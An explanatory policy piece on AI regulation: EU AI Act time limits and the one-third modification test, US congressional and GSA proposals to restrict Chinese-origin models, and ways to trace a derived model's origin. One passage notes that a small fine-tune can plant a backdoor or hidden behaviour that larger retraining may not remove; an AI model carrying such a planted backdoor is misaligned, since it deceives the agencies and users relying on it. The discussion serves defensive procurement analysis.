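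An investigation could come years after a model's release. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years. Modifiers therefore have reason to keep records of their compute and data even if they are well below the threshold.

The EU also revised the AI Act's implementation in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. The main changes that ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes are delays to some requirements, simpler duties for smaller organizations and wider bans on harmful uses such as non-consensual intimate deepfakes. The one-third figure comes from the guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission could change it without new legislation. It has said it may do so as technology and the market evolve.

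### Rules based on a model's country of origin

The EU test depends on how much a modifier changed, while some US lawmakers want rules that depend on where a model came from. Their proposals, which are not law, appear in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), whose findings were announced on November 20. The report makes 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

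The House Homeland Security Committee acknowledges that tracing derived models is much harder than finding a piece of foreign equipment, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The inquiry examined three companies, including Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

An earlier draft federal rule shows how hard it is to define a model's origin. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, published a draft contract clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". It is unclear whether a Chinese model fine-tuned in California would meet that definition. Lawyers writing on JD Supra warned that the requirement extended to foreign open-source models used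 as components. Kramarczyk and Robbins reported that the agency revised the draft in June after criticism of this and other terms. According to Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), a final version became mandatory on October 19.

The answer for a derived model depends on which rule an agency adopts. The table applies three possible rules to four invented models.

| Model | Country of the base model | Country of the last developer to pass the one-third test | Any Chinese contribution to the weights |
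|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese base, small American fine-tune | China | China | Yes |
| Chinese base, American training with three times its compute | China | United States | Yes |
| American base, small Chinese fine-tune | United States | United States | Yes |
| American model trained from random weights on text from a Chinese model | United States | United States | No |

If the concern is hidden behavior, only the rule in the last column makes sense, because a small fine-tune can plant a backdoor and a large one may not remove it. That rule would exclude a merge with even a 5% share from a Chinese parent, but it would still miss traits passed on through training on generated text. The rule could be extended to cover teacher models, but it would then count many Chinese models as partly American, because the committees also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted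 from American models.

The committees' proposed AI bill of materials, a list of a system's components, could help establish a model's origin. For a derived model, it would need to name the base model and every later modification, ideally with a hash of each set of weights. But a contractor can list only the ancestor models it knows about, and suppliers who have hidden a model's origin are unlikely to disclose it on the list.

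An agency could check the list by requiring access to the weights and running an independence test against the main Chinese base models. A match should survive ordinary fine-tuning, averaging and quantization. The agency would have to compare base models because an American and a Chinese fine-tune of Llama would also match each other. A negative result would rule out only the models tested. A contractor that rents access to someone else's model might also have no weights to hand over.

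The accusation against Upstage was discredited within three days, but under a procurement ban the company could have lost a contract. An agency should therefore give the contractor a chance to respond with training logs and checkpoints.
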